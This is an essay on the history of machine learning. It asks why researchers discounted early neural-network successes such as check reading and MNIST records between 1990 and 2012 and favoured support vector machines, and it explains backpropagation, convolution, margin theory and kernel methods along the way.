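# Early neural network successes and why the field discounted them, 1990 to 2012

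## Neural networks and their rivals, 1986 to 2012

A neural network is a computer model made of layers of simple connected units. It learns a task from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Between about 1990 and 2011 such networks read bank checks, matched or beat every rival method on handwritten digits, steered vehicles, won handwriting contests and set records using graphics cards. Over the same years most researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that improve with data) and in computer vision came to think that better methods had replaced them. That opinion lasted until 2012, when a network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Whether the opinion was a mistake depends on how much evidence each success provided at the time, and judging that takes some knowledge of how the methods work.

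### Units, weights and backpropagation

A single unit does very little. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. With inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, it computes

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad y = f(z),$$

where $f$ in the 1990s was usually S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The bend is essential, because with a straight line for $f$ any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. A layer is a set of units side by side that all take their inputs from the layer before. In a network for reading digits, the input is the darkness of each pixel, and the last layer has ten units, one per digit. The layers in between are "hidden": no training example specifies what their outputs should be. The plain design, in which every unit connects to every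 unit of the next layer, is the multilayer perceptron (MLP).

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s mostly trained networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network cannot even compute "one or the other but not both" for two inputs. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in a 1969 book, which stopped most work on the approach, as the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Tom Mitchell recounts in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026). Hidden layers remove the limit, but training them requires working out how much each weight in the middle contributed to an error in the output.

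Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how each weight in a network affects its error. Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a loss function, such as half the squared difference, measures how far the output $y$ is from the correct value $t$. This loss changes with $y$ at the rate $y - t$. Multiplying that rate by the slope of the activation function, $f'(z)$, gives the loss's sensitivity to the unit's total input $z$, and multiplying again by the input $x_i$ gives its sensitivity to the weight $w_i$. For a unit one layer closer to the input, the procedure takes the loss's sensitivity to the total input of each unit it feeds, multiplies it by the connecting weight, adds the results, and then multiplies by the slope and inputs as before. One backward pass covers every weight in the network. Each weight then moves a small step in the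 direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of examples. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's main advocates, call it "nothing more than a practical application of the chain rule".

The share of the training examples that the finished network gets wrong is its training error. This is a poor guide to its worth, since a network with enough weights can simply memorise. What counts is the test error, the share it gets wrong among examples that played no part in training. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give a rule for the gap between the two that theory and experiment both support:

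$$E_{test} - E_{train} \approx k\,(h/P)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the number of training examples, $h$ is the machine's capacity (roughly, the variety of patterns it can fit), $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the gap therefore takes between two and four times as many examples. Extra capacity lowers the training error but widens the gap. Much of the later argument over networks concerns this trade-off, because a large, flexible network needs either a lot of data or a way to reduce its capacity without losing its ability to fit.

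### Local filters and shared weights

An MLP has no information about which pixels in an image are neighbours. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper from Microsoft, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt point out that if someone shuffled the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule and retrained the network, the results would not change. An MLP would also have to learn from examples, separately for each position, that a seven moved two pixels to the left is still a seven.

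A convolutional network builds both facts into its structure. Each unit in its early layers connects only to a small patch of the image, say 5 by 5 pixels, and acts as a filter that responds to something like an edge or the end of a stroke. Units that apply the same filter at different places share one set of weights, so a filter that is useful in one corner is available everywhere.

Local connections and weight sharing greatly reduce the number of weights in a convolutional layer. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. A 5 by 5 filter fits into such an image at 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so covering the image takes 576 units. If each unit connected to all 784 pixels, the layer would need 451,584 weights. Connecting each unit only to its own 5 by 5 patch reduces this to 14,400, and sharing the same weights across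 all units reduces it to 25, plus one bias.

LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, had six such filters in its first layer, with 156 adjustable parameters and 122,304 connections. The whole network had 345,308 connections but only 60,000 adjustable parameters. Between the filtering layers, it averaged small blocks of outputs, which blurred a feature's exact position but kept its rough one. Later layers combined simple features into more complex ones. Backpropagation set all the filters, so nobody had to design them to detect edges.

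People built knowledge about images into convolutional networks by designing them to look at small patches and treat all positions alike. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged this in 1998, writing that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. A sceptic could fairly ask how much of a convolutional network's success came from learning and how much from the built-in design.

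### Hand-designed features and the support vector machine

Recognition systems in those years usually had two stages. A feature extractor turned the raw image or sound into a short list of measurements that people had chosen because they seemed informative. A general-purpose classifier then learned from examples to sort those lists into categories. According to the 1998 account, most of the design effort went into the extractor, the system's accuracy depended largely on the designer's ingenuity, and the extractor had to be redesigned for each new problem.

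Raw pixels are a poor basis for telling objects apart. LeCun and colleagues, in their 2015 review, give the example of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have almost no pixels in common, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may match closely. A simple classifier working on raw pixels will group the Samoyed with the wolf. To avoid this, either a person must design measurements that ignore pose and pick up the difference between the animals, or the system must learn them.

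The best-known classifier for the second stage was the support vector machine (SVM). It treats each training example as a point, placed according to its measurements, so that two categories form two clouds. Of the many boundaries that could separate the clouds, an SVM picks the one with the widest empty strip on either side, on the reasoning that a new point slightly away from the old ones will then still fall on the correct side. Only the examples at the edge of the strip, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so removing the others would not move it. Where the clouds overlap, the method allows some points on the wrong side but penalizes them. If no straight boundary will do, the SVM uses a kernel, a fixed function that scores how similar two examples are. It then classifies a new input by its weighted similarity to the support vectors, which lets the boundary curve. Methods that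 work by such comparisons are called kernel machines.

Comparisons between neural networks and SVMs were of two kinds, which people at the time did not always distinguish. An MLP can classify hand-designed features, which is the same job an SVM does, so comparing the two only tests which is the better classifier. A convolutional network that works from raw pixels replaces both the hand-designed features and the classifier, so comparing it with an SVM also tests whether machines can find better features than people can. A narrow win or loss in the first kind of comparison is little evidence about the second.

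### From 1986 to 2012

Backpropagation reached a wide audience in October 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature*. They stressed that the procedure creates useful new features in the hidden units, which earlier methods such as the perceptron's learning rule did not. They did not invent it, and Hinton told Mitchell that several groups had found it before. But the paper started a wave of enthusiasm that lasted into the 1990s, and the first high-profile product came from Bell Labs, whose digit recognition went into NCR's commercial check-reading machines in 1996, according to *Between the Booms*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM.

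SVMs and other kernel methods spread from the mid-1990s through the following decade, as did probabilistic models and ensembles, which let many simple classifiers vote. It is hard to date exactly when neural networks fell out of favour. The same column describes them as a new and exciting subject for computer science students in the mid-1990s, while Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that they had lost favour within the previous five years. The decline was probably gradual, and the record doesn't support a start much earlier than 1996.

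Interest revived around 2006 among a small group of researchers whom the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together. They trained a network one layer at a time on unlabelled examples, with each layer learning to reconstruct the activity of the one below, and then applied backpropagation to the whole network. Researchers later found that this "pre-training" was necessary only for small data sets. Hinton called the work deep learning, after the many layers between input and output, and the name outlasted the technique. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, which asks systems to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was a little more than half that of its best rival.

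### Who held the consensus, and who did not

"The consensus" here means the opinion, at general machine learning and computer vision conferences from about 1996 to 2011, that better methods had superseded neural networks. According to the 2015 review, researchers widely thought that a system could not learn several stages of useful features with little prior knowledge, and that training by small downhill steps would get stuck in poor local minima, settings from which no small change to the weights reduces the error. The consensus also had a practical basis. Hinton, who never shared it, concedes in an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* that rival methods in the 1990s were easier for a novice and "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems".

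The 2015 review says that neural networks were "largely forsaken" by machine learning and ignored in computer vision and speech recognition. Its three authors were on the losing side in those years, and people who eventually win tend to remember the opposition as total. But witnesses without that stake agree on the main point. Mitchell, whose own early work was on learning symbolic descriptions, says that neural networks were "very scarce" in machine learning by 2012 and that the field had scoffed at them. Fei-Fei Li, who did not create the ImageNet collection with neural networks in mind, writes in a memoir that most of her colleagues saw them as "a dusty artifact". Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which quotes Li, also describes its author's 2008 artificial intelligence course at Princeton, where both the lecture and the textbook gave the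 impression that neural networks were a backwater. There is also evidence from the period itself. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, noted that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was correlated with rejection.

Outside those conferences, neural networks remained an accepted method in document analysis, the field concerned with getting machines to read forms, addresses and handwriting. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial character-recognition systems used them. In 2003 Simard and colleagues reported the lowest error on MNIST to date, 0.4%, with a convolutional network, and cited other groups that had also found networks to be the best available method for such work. Microsoft went on to deploy several convolutional systems for reading print and handwriting. Even so, convolutional networks were unpopular with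 engineers, which Simard and colleagues blamed on how awkward they were to program.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a neural network group in Lugano, Switzerland, throughout the years when the method was out of favor, also objects to the word "forsaken." He calls it misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a reply to the 2015 review. His main evidence is a traffic-sign contest that convolutional networks won in 2011, a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The objection is fair as a point about the history of the method, since networks were winning public contests before 2012. But the review's phrase still seems about right as a description of opinion, because the people who ran the large vision conferences had not changed their minds by 2011, and some of them did so publicly within months of AlexNet.

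### What the successes were worth as evidence

The networks worked, most generalists discounted them, and the generalists turned out to be wrong about the networks' future. Those facts are not in dispute, but whether the generalists misjudged the evidence they had at the time is still an open question.

One explanation for why the field discounted the early successes is that they proved little. Reading digits and checks involved small, clean images and few symbols, and rival methods did almost as well. Photographs required larger networks, and nobody before about 2009 had both the labelled images and the processors to train them. On this view, SVMs were a sensible choice in 2000, and it was the data and hardware that changed by 2012.

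The other answer starts from the similarity between AlexNet and the networks of the 1990s. AlexNet differed mainly in size, with 60 million adjustable parameters to LeNet-5's 60,000, as Understanding AI notes. If the same design and learning procedure needed only scale, then the check readers and digit-recognition records were early evidence of a trend, and the field had that evidence for fifteen years.

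However impressive it is, a working check reader supports the view that neural networks were about to overtake everything only so far as it was more likely to appear if that view was true than if networks would remain a useful tool for reading digits. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of one gives no reason to change one's opinion. The dispute is about how far above one the ratio was for each of these successes, and whether anyone could have told at the time.

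## The case that the early successes proved little

The main rival to neural networks came from Larry Jackel's group at Bell Labs, which had also produced the check reader. In the early 1990s the group included LeCun, who was building convolutional networks, and Vladimir Vapnik, who had worked on the theory of learning in Russia since the 1960s. Isabelle Guyon, in *Data Mining History*, recalls sharing an office with Vapnik and having heated discussions there. Vapnik was promoting an algorithm from the 1960s that looked for the widest gap between two classes, while nearly everyone else in the group was working on multilayer perceptrons. Guyon's husband, Bernhard Boser, was designing hardware for them.

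Boser decided to implement Vapnik's maximum-margin method in the three months before he and Guyon moved to Berkeley. The first version, which drew only straight boundaries, had some success, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the input measurements. Guyon proposed getting the same effect with a shortcut, now known as the kernel trick, from a 1964 method. Vapnik resisted at first because the inventors of that method had belonged to a competing team at his old institute, but Boser tried the shortcut and it worked. So the most influential sceptics worked alongside the people who built the best networks, and they tested their own method on the same digits.

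### The widest margin

An SVM assigns an example $x$ to one of two classes according to the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, the same kind of weighted sum that a single network unit computes. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class of training example $x_i$. The distance from $x_i$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x_i + b|$ divided by $|w|$, the length of the weight vector. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ leaves the boundary where it was, so the scale is free, and the convention is to choose it so that the nearest examples score exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Those examples then lie $1/|w|$ from the boundary, and the empty strip is $2/|w|$ wide. The widest strip therefore goes with the shortest $w$:

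$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}|w|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

This problem has only one best $w$. Suppose two different weight vectors met every constraint and tied for shortest. Their midpoint would also meet every constraint, because the constraints are linear, and it would be shorter than either, which is a contradiction. The search also cannot get stuck at a worse solution, because moving straight towards a better one stays within the constraints and improves the result at once. Mathematicians call such problems convex. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, counted this as an important advantage over methods whose answer depends on the starting point.

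A network with hidden units offers no such guarantee. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, produces a different setting of the weights that computes exactly the same function. Halfway between the two settings, the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and will usually do worse. The loss therefore has at least two separate low points with higher values between them, and real networks have a great many low points.

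Real classes often overlap, and then no boundary meets every constraint. Finding the boundary with the fewest training errors is a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, got round this by penalising the amount $\xi_i$ by which each example falls short. In its simplest form the objective becomes

$$\min\ \tfrac{1}{2}|w|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

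and it is still convex. The user chooses one number, $C$, which sets how much a wide strip is worth against errors on the training examples.

### The kernel trick

A straight boundary is too simple for most tasks. One remedy is to add products of the inputs, such as $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, to the list of measurements, because a straight boundary in the longer list is a curve in the original one. But the list grows quickly. With 200 inputs, according to Cortes and Vapnik, adding products of up to four or five of them can require a billion-dimensional space.

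The solution relies on the fact that the best $w$ is a weighted sum of training examples, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, in which only the support vectors have a weight $\alpha_i$ above zero. Substituting this into the original problem for cleanly separated classes gives

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i \alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j y_i y_j\,(x_i \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

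The examples now appear only in pairs, as dot products, and the same is true when the machine classifies something new. So the program never needs the long lists of features, as long as it can get their dot products some other way.

The kernel $K(u,v) = (u \cdot v + 1)^2$ accounts for products of two inputs without listing them. If $u = (1,2)$ and $v = (3,1)$, their dot product is 5, so $K = 36$. Computing the six features $1, \sqrt2u_1, \sqrt2u_2, u_1^2, u_2^2, \sqrt2u_1u_2$ for each vector and taking the dot product gives $1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12$, which is also 36. The kernel saves very little work with two inputs. With the 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 digit and products of up to seven, the explicit list has about $10^{16}$ entries, while the kernel takes 256 multiplications, a sum and a seventh power. Other kernels give other families of curves. Any function that meets a known mathematical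 condition can be used as a kernel, and the optimization problem remains convex.

A machine with $10^{16}$ features ought to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones. The reason it need not do so is the part of the theory that impressed people most. Since the support vectors alone fix the boundary, retraining without any other example changes nothing, and the machine still classifies that example correctly. Only support vectors can go wrong, so for classes that separate cleanly

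$$E[\text{test error}] \le \frac{E[m]}{P}$$

where $m$ is the number of support vectors, $P$ is the number of training examples and $E$ is the average over possible training sets. The number of features does not come into it. Cortes and Vapnik checked this on 7,300 postal digits. Going from products of three pixels to products of seven multiplied the features by ten billion, but the average number of support vectors only rose from 148 to 190. The formula put the error of each single-digit classifier at no more than 3%, and the actual figure never exceeded 1.5%.

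### What networks lacked

*The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999; first published in 1995) derived neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs) from the trade-off between training error and capacity. A network's designer fixes the capacity by choosing an architecture, and training then reduces the error, so the designer has to guess the right size before training starts. An SVM instead holds the training error fixed, at zero if possible, and reduces the capacity.

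Vapnik's book also raised practical objections. Training is slow and ends in one of many local minima, depending on the starting weights. The steepness of the S-shaped curve also affects the result, and people chose both it and the starting weights by rules of thumb. Vapnik concluded that networks "are not well-controlled learning machines", but granted that they did well in many applications. He credited this to designers who made up for the mathematical shortcomings with "the high art of engineering".

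In a 2012 lecture on the history of backpropagation, Hinton conceded most of this, saying that SVMs needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. Hinton also granted that, apart from convolutional networks, networks with several hidden layers had done nothing impressive beyond toy examples, and recommended trying an SVM for noisy data with few measurements and little structure. But Hinton disagreed about the cause, blaming computers that had been thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that had been hundreds of times too small, and initial weights so small that the error signal died out on its way back through the layers. That may well be right, but a researcher in 1999 who saw deep networks fail had no easy way to tell a bad method from a good one with too little data.

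Theory for networks existed by then, but it was thin. *Generalization and the Size of the Weights in Neural Networks*, a 1996 conference paper, points out that networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights, which the existing bounds gave no reason to expect. It argues that when a network performs well and its weights are not too big, the size of the weights governs how well it generalises. This was progress, but it gave practitioners much less than the SVM's guarantee of a single solution.

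### Skilled engineering or a better method

A benchmark on 60,000 digits shows why the sceptics cared so much about tuning. Bell Labs already had a good convolutional network, LeNet-1. Its errors suggested that it needed more capacity, and the group developed LeNet-4 through a series of experiments with the architecture. Cortes and Vapnik had two weeks, enough time to try only one type of SVM. They chose its kernel from experience with the postal digits and did no preprocessing. Both systems got 1.1% of the test digits wrong. Like an MLP, the SVM would have scored the same if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way.

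This comparison is slightly too favourable to the SVM. Cortes and Vapnik first centred, straightened and smoothed the postal digit images, which is also tailoring. Vapnik also thought that SVMs would probably need some built-in knowledge of the task to match the best network result. Still, the difference in effort was large.

When specialists spend years fitting a network to a task and it wins, the score reflects the learning method, the knowledge they built in and their own skill, and nobody can separate the three afterwards. We would expect such wins if networks are better in general, but almost as often if they are merely a flexible tool that rewards hard work. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the win is good engineering but weak evidence about the method's future. In a 1994 comment on a review of the field, the statistician Leo Breiman described researchers who hand-tailored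 their methods to each problem, judged them by error rates and did little systematic work on when one method beats another. He liked these researchers and meant much of this as praise.

Bienenstock and Geman (1994) were harsher in *Comment*, a response to the same review. They wrote that after about ten years of intense activity, industry had few concrete applications, many of the reported ones were only demonstrations, and cruder special-purpose programs often did better. They considered isolated digits a special case because the shapes were few and simple and the training sets very large. On such problems, copying the label of the most similar stored example did nearly as well as a network, and often better. Success on them was mostly interpolation between similar examples, and it gave little reason to expect success on photographs of objects.

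Some network researchers accepted the sceptics' standard. One was Paul Werbos, who had published an early version of backpropagation in 1974. In the slides for *Time-Series Prediction*, he applauded a forecasting competition for testing general-purpose methods and told network engineers to fix their weakness in general-purpose software.

LeCun rejects the part of the argument that rests on theory. In an interview for Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*, he calls SVMs a really cool idea but a tangent, because they do not learn representations. He says it is completely wrong methodologically to drop a method that works better because the theory does not cover it. The principle is hard to dispute, but it assumes that networks did work better. The sceptics doubted this, and they could point to a tie on the 1.1% benchmark. The argument from tuning also does not depend on theory, because a method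 that gives most users a good result on the first try has a practical advantage whether or not anyone can prove why.

### The 1995 bet

The two camps stayed on good terms. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a joint abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Cortes, Vapnik and others, groups networks and SVMs together as gradient-based learning algorithms. In 1995 Jackel and Vapnik wrote down their disagreement as a bet, which Hinton showed to students in the 2012 lecture.

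Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory, with conditions and bounds, explaining why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. Vapnik bet that there would not, with a clause that he would win anyway if he developed the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks.

Hinton says both men were wrong about the obstacle. He thinks neural networks were held back by a lack of big enough computers and data sets, and that they were neither hopeless nor waiting for a theory. As a judgment on the bet, this is a bit unfair to Vapnik, who was right that no adequate theory would arrive by 2000. His 2005 prediction did fail, and by 2003 Simard and colleagues at Microsoft were already recommending convolutional networks. Vapnik expected a method that nobody could explain to die out, but engineers kept using it because it worked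 for reading handwriting.

Vapnik was less certain in print, writing in the 1995 text that nobody had yet proved the practical advantages of SVMs, and that a few years would show whether they captured something basic about learning or were "the next cul-de-sac". By the 1999 edition, Vapnik had added a note that a lot of evidence had since supported SVMs as a general approach.

### What would have refuted the sceptics

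Some of the sceptics' claims were specific enough to be proven wrong. Vapnik believed that real problems have many weak features, that it matters little which ones a system uses, and that the skill is in combining them. If he was right, a network that learns its own features should do little better than an SVM with any reasonable kernel. Strong evidence against his view would have been a network beating a well-run SVM by a wide margin on the same raw images, but the two tied on digits, which could not settle the question.

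Bienenstock and Geman wrote that recognising objects would require representations that barely change with pose, shape or lighting, and that learning these from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets". A network that learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, without starting from a hand-designed description, would refute that, although a defender could argue that its training set was not "realistic". In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had gone further, suggesting that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult perception problems whatever hardware ran them. That would be wrong only if essentially the same design became good at a hard task just by growing larger and training for longer on more examples.

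The sceptics also had reason to expect methods to perform more alike as data grew. Vapnik noted that a matching method with built-in knowledge of how digits deform was far ahead on the small postal collection but had lost its lead with 60,000 examples. A network whose lead over SVMs grew with the number of examples would have weakened the sceptics' case.

Testing the complaint about tuning required people who had not invented the network to apply it, with little redesign, to several unrelated tasks and see whether it beat other methods. The complaint about unrepeatable results was easier to check. Even in 1995, anyone with a small network and some time could have trained it from fifty random starts and compared the test errors. Nearly equal errors would have meant that local minima mattered much less than the theory suggested.

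## The case that they were signs of what was coming

LeCun and colleagues ended their 1998 paper by predicting that recognition systems would rely more and more on learning, and perform better as a result, as training data became plentiful, computers got faster and people understood learning algorithms better. They based this on the short history of pattern recognition, in which a larger role for learning seemed to have improved results every time.

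Anyone who designs a feature extractor by hand assumes that a person can capture everything relevant in an image, which LeCun and colleagues thought was probably false. No classifier can recover what the extractor has thrown away, so more data helps such a system only up to a limit that its designer set unknowingly. A network that learns its own filters can be made larger to benefit from more data. LeNet-1 suited the computers of 1989, when a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than anyone had. By 1998, training LeNet-5 took two to three days on one processor.

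They also argued that handwriting came early because large databases existed only for problems with a big market. In their view, learning could replace hand design once there were cheap, fast machines, large databases and methods able to handle raw images. If they were right, other tasks would follow as large databases became available for them, and the digit results were early evidence of a general trend. But if digits were a special case, as Bienenstock and Geman thought, the results were weak evidence of what learning could do with photographs.

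But someone could have accepted the forecast about learned features and still favored SVMs. An SVM that works from raw pixels also relies on learning instead of hand-designed features, and in 1998 it was already close to the best networks at recognizing digits. LeCun and colleagues expected it to improve. They also wrote that the networks' advantage would "become more striking" as databases grew, but they were discussing speed and memory.

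### Why stored examples can run out

Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, tried to close that gap. A kernel machine computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(u,v) = e^{-|u-v|^2/\sigma^2}$$

and picks a class by the sign of $f(x)$. The weights $\alpha_i$ of the stored examples $x_i$ may be negative here. $K$ is the Gaussian kernel, a very common choice. It is close to 1 when two inputs nearly match and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so each stored example votes mainly on inputs near it. The width $\sigma$ sets how near.

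This works well when similar inputs usually belong to the same class. Suppose a machine must name the colour at any point along a row of 20 tiles that alternate between black and white. The colour changes 19 times, and a machine using Gaussians of one width needs at least one stored example for every two changes. It therefore needs at least ten examples for this row and at least 500 for a row of 1,000 tiles. But the rule "odd tiles are black" covers a row of any length.

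Parity is a much worse case. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the task is to say whether the number of ones is even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so all of an input's nearest neighbours belong to the other class, and a vote among them gives the wrong answer. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux proved in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least $2^{d-1}$ stored examples to classify every string correctly.

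The proof first leaves out the constant $b$ and pairs each string ending in 0 with the string that differs only in its last bit, giving them weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. Squared distance adds up bit by bit, so the second string's similarity to any string ending in 0 is the first string's similarity times a fixed factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. On strings ending in 0, the machine therefore acts like a smaller one with weights $\alpha_0 + \gamma\alpha_1$, which has to solve parity with one bit fewer. On strings ending in 1, the weights are $\alpha_1 + \gamma\alpha_0$ and the labels are reversed. A one-bit machine needs weights of opposite sign for its two strings. By induction on the number of bits, the two sums must always have opposite signs, which is impossible if $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ have the same sign or either is zero. So every string needs its own stored example, and putting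 $b$ back reduces the number needed by at most half.

For 20 bits, half of the possible patterns is 524,288. A layered machine can instead compare the bits in pairs, checking whether the two differ, then compare the results in pairs until one is left. That takes 19 comparisons in five rounds, and a few network units can do each comparison. The layers help because later ones reuse the results of earlier ones, while a kernel machine has to go from input to answer in one matching step.

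Bengio and LeCun argued that recognizing images is more like computing parity than it seems. A capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same place than with another U a few pixels away, so comparing pixels matches the U to the O. Suppose a pattern has two small shapes, each of which can appear in any of 1,000 places. A machine that matches whole images needs a million templates, one for every combination. Local filters look for each shape separately, which takes 2,000 checks. Background clutter multiplies the number of templates again but adds little work for the filters.

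The theorem is correct but narrower than the argument built on it. It assumes Gaussians of a single width centred on the input strings. If the machine can place its centres freely, which amounts to learning its first layer, $d+1$ Gaussians are enough. The theorem also does not cover the kernels built from products of pixels that Cortes and Vapnik used on digits. Bengio and LeCun objected to those only in general terms, saying that they behave badly away from the training examples. A small layered solution exists, but backpropagation may not find it from a few examples. Bengio and LeCun conceded that most researchers still saw training deep networks as a difficult challenge.

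### Toys on cluttered backgrounds

LeCun's group had built a test called NORB that could help show whether recognising objects really resembles parity. It used grey-scale stereo photographs of 50 toy animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Half the toys were for training and the other half for testing, so memorising individual toys didn't help. On plain backgrounds, an SVM working from raw pixels got 11.6% wrong and a convolutional network about 6%. The group then shifted, rotated and rescaled the toys and put them on cluttered backgrounds, with 291,600 image pairs for training. The SVM's error rose to 43.3%, while the network's was 7.2%. The network also took about half as much computing time as the SVM to train and about a fiftieth as much to classify an image.

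This looks like the wide margin on the same raw images that would have counted against Vapnik, who thought the choice of features mattered little. It does count against the view that an SVM with a standard kernel can do without good features. But computer vision researchers usually designed features before using an SVM, and anyone who believed in hand design would also have expected an SVM to fail on raw pixels. The result therefore hardly helps decide between the view that networks will win and the view that people must design good features. Testing a hand-designed system on NORB could have helped, but the chapter did not include one.

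In a further run, the group removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the features the network had learned. The error fell to 5.9%, lower than with either method alone, which showed that the SVM classified well when its input was better than pixels.

### Already better, or better later

Supporters of neural networks made two claims, often without separating them. The stronger claim was that networks already outperformed other methods, which LeCun and colleagues argued for handwritten digits in 1998, Simard and colleagues for document analysis in 2003, and Bengio and LeCun for raw images of objects in 2007. The other was that networks would outperform other methods on harder tasks once there was enough data and computing power.

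In *Panel on Shape Representation*, his 2008 slides for a discussion among vision researchers, LeCun conceded that learning the features had so far worked less well for objects than for handwriting. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, a convolutional network that learned only from labelled examples recognised 20% of the images. Adding a stage of learning from unlabelled images raised this to 54%, but a system whose filters followed a fixed formula reached 59%. LeCun wrote that ordinary training succeeded only on tasks with few classes and many examples. In a later interview quoted by Deep Dojo, he said it had failed because vision data sets had only a few thousand training images, so networks learned those perfectly and did badly on new ones.

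Bengio and LeCun also argued that growth in data should favour networks, because most algorithms for training kernel machines took time at least proportional to the square of the number of examples. Ten times the data therefore meant at least a hundred times the computation. Training a network in small steps, one example at a time, avoids this quadratic growth. They wanted methods that could handle millions of adjustable parameters and very large training sets, and AlexNet fit that description five years later.

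Hinton's position was also conditional, though the evidence for this is retrospective. In interviews from late 2014, summarised in KDnuggets' *Talking Machine*, he said that all three were convinced networks would work in the end and that it was "just a question of time". Bengio, by his own account, set out to show mathematically why the alternatives would fail on ambitious problems, which is a claim about the limits of those methods more than about what networks could do at the time.

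The stronger case is the conditional one, that the early successes were signs of what networks would do if they were scaled up. Someone who holds this view can agree with the sceptics that networks were losing on photographs in 2008, and disagree only about what would happen there at a larger scale.

### The detour through pretraining

The supporters were wrong about how to get there. Many of them accepted that deep networks got stuck when trained from random weights, and from 2006 their remedy was layer-by-layer pretraining. The version that Bengio and LeCun describe works as follows:

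1. Take the first layer and give it a temporary partner that tries to reconstruct the layer's input from its output. Adjust both on unlabelled examples until the reconstruction is good, so that the layer keeps most of the information in its input.
2. Pass all the examples through the first layer, treat its outputs as new data, and train a second layer on them in the same way. Repeat for as many layers as the network has.
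3. Discard the partners, add an output layer, and train the whole network on labelled examples with backpropagation.

A pretrained network differs from an ordinary one only in its starting weights, but pretraining did help. Among methods that did not use the fact that the inputs were images, a pretrained network got 0.95% of the MNIST test digits wrong, against 1.4% for an SVM and about 1.5% for a network without pretraining. In a summer school lecture, LeCun (2007) called training "Deep Belief Networks", Hinton's name for such stacks, "a necessary step" towards vision that copes with changes in pose and lighting. One set of LeCun's slides uses "deep learning" to mean unsupervised training layer by layer. As late as February 2011, according to a list of talks kept by CBLL, his laboratory at New York University, he was presenting convolutional networks as networks to be trained first on unlabelled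 images and then refined with labels.

Their own results suggested that pretraining mattered less than this. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that convolutional networks trained well without it, and they had no definite explanation. For one such network, pretraining cut the MNIST error from 0.70% to 0.60%, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000. With distorted copies of the training digits added, the best pretrained network reached 0.39%, but Simard and colleagues had reached 0.40% with ordinary training. A plain network with one hidden layer, trained with the distorted digits, got 0.70%, well ahead of the plain pretrained network that lacked them. Artificial extra data had helped more than pretraining, although making it took some knowledge of how handwriting varies.

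LeCun and Bengio had also been closer to the truth earlier. In their 1998 paper, they reported that local minima did not seem to be a major problem in practice, and guessed that networks larger than the task required had enough extra dimensions for training to get around them.

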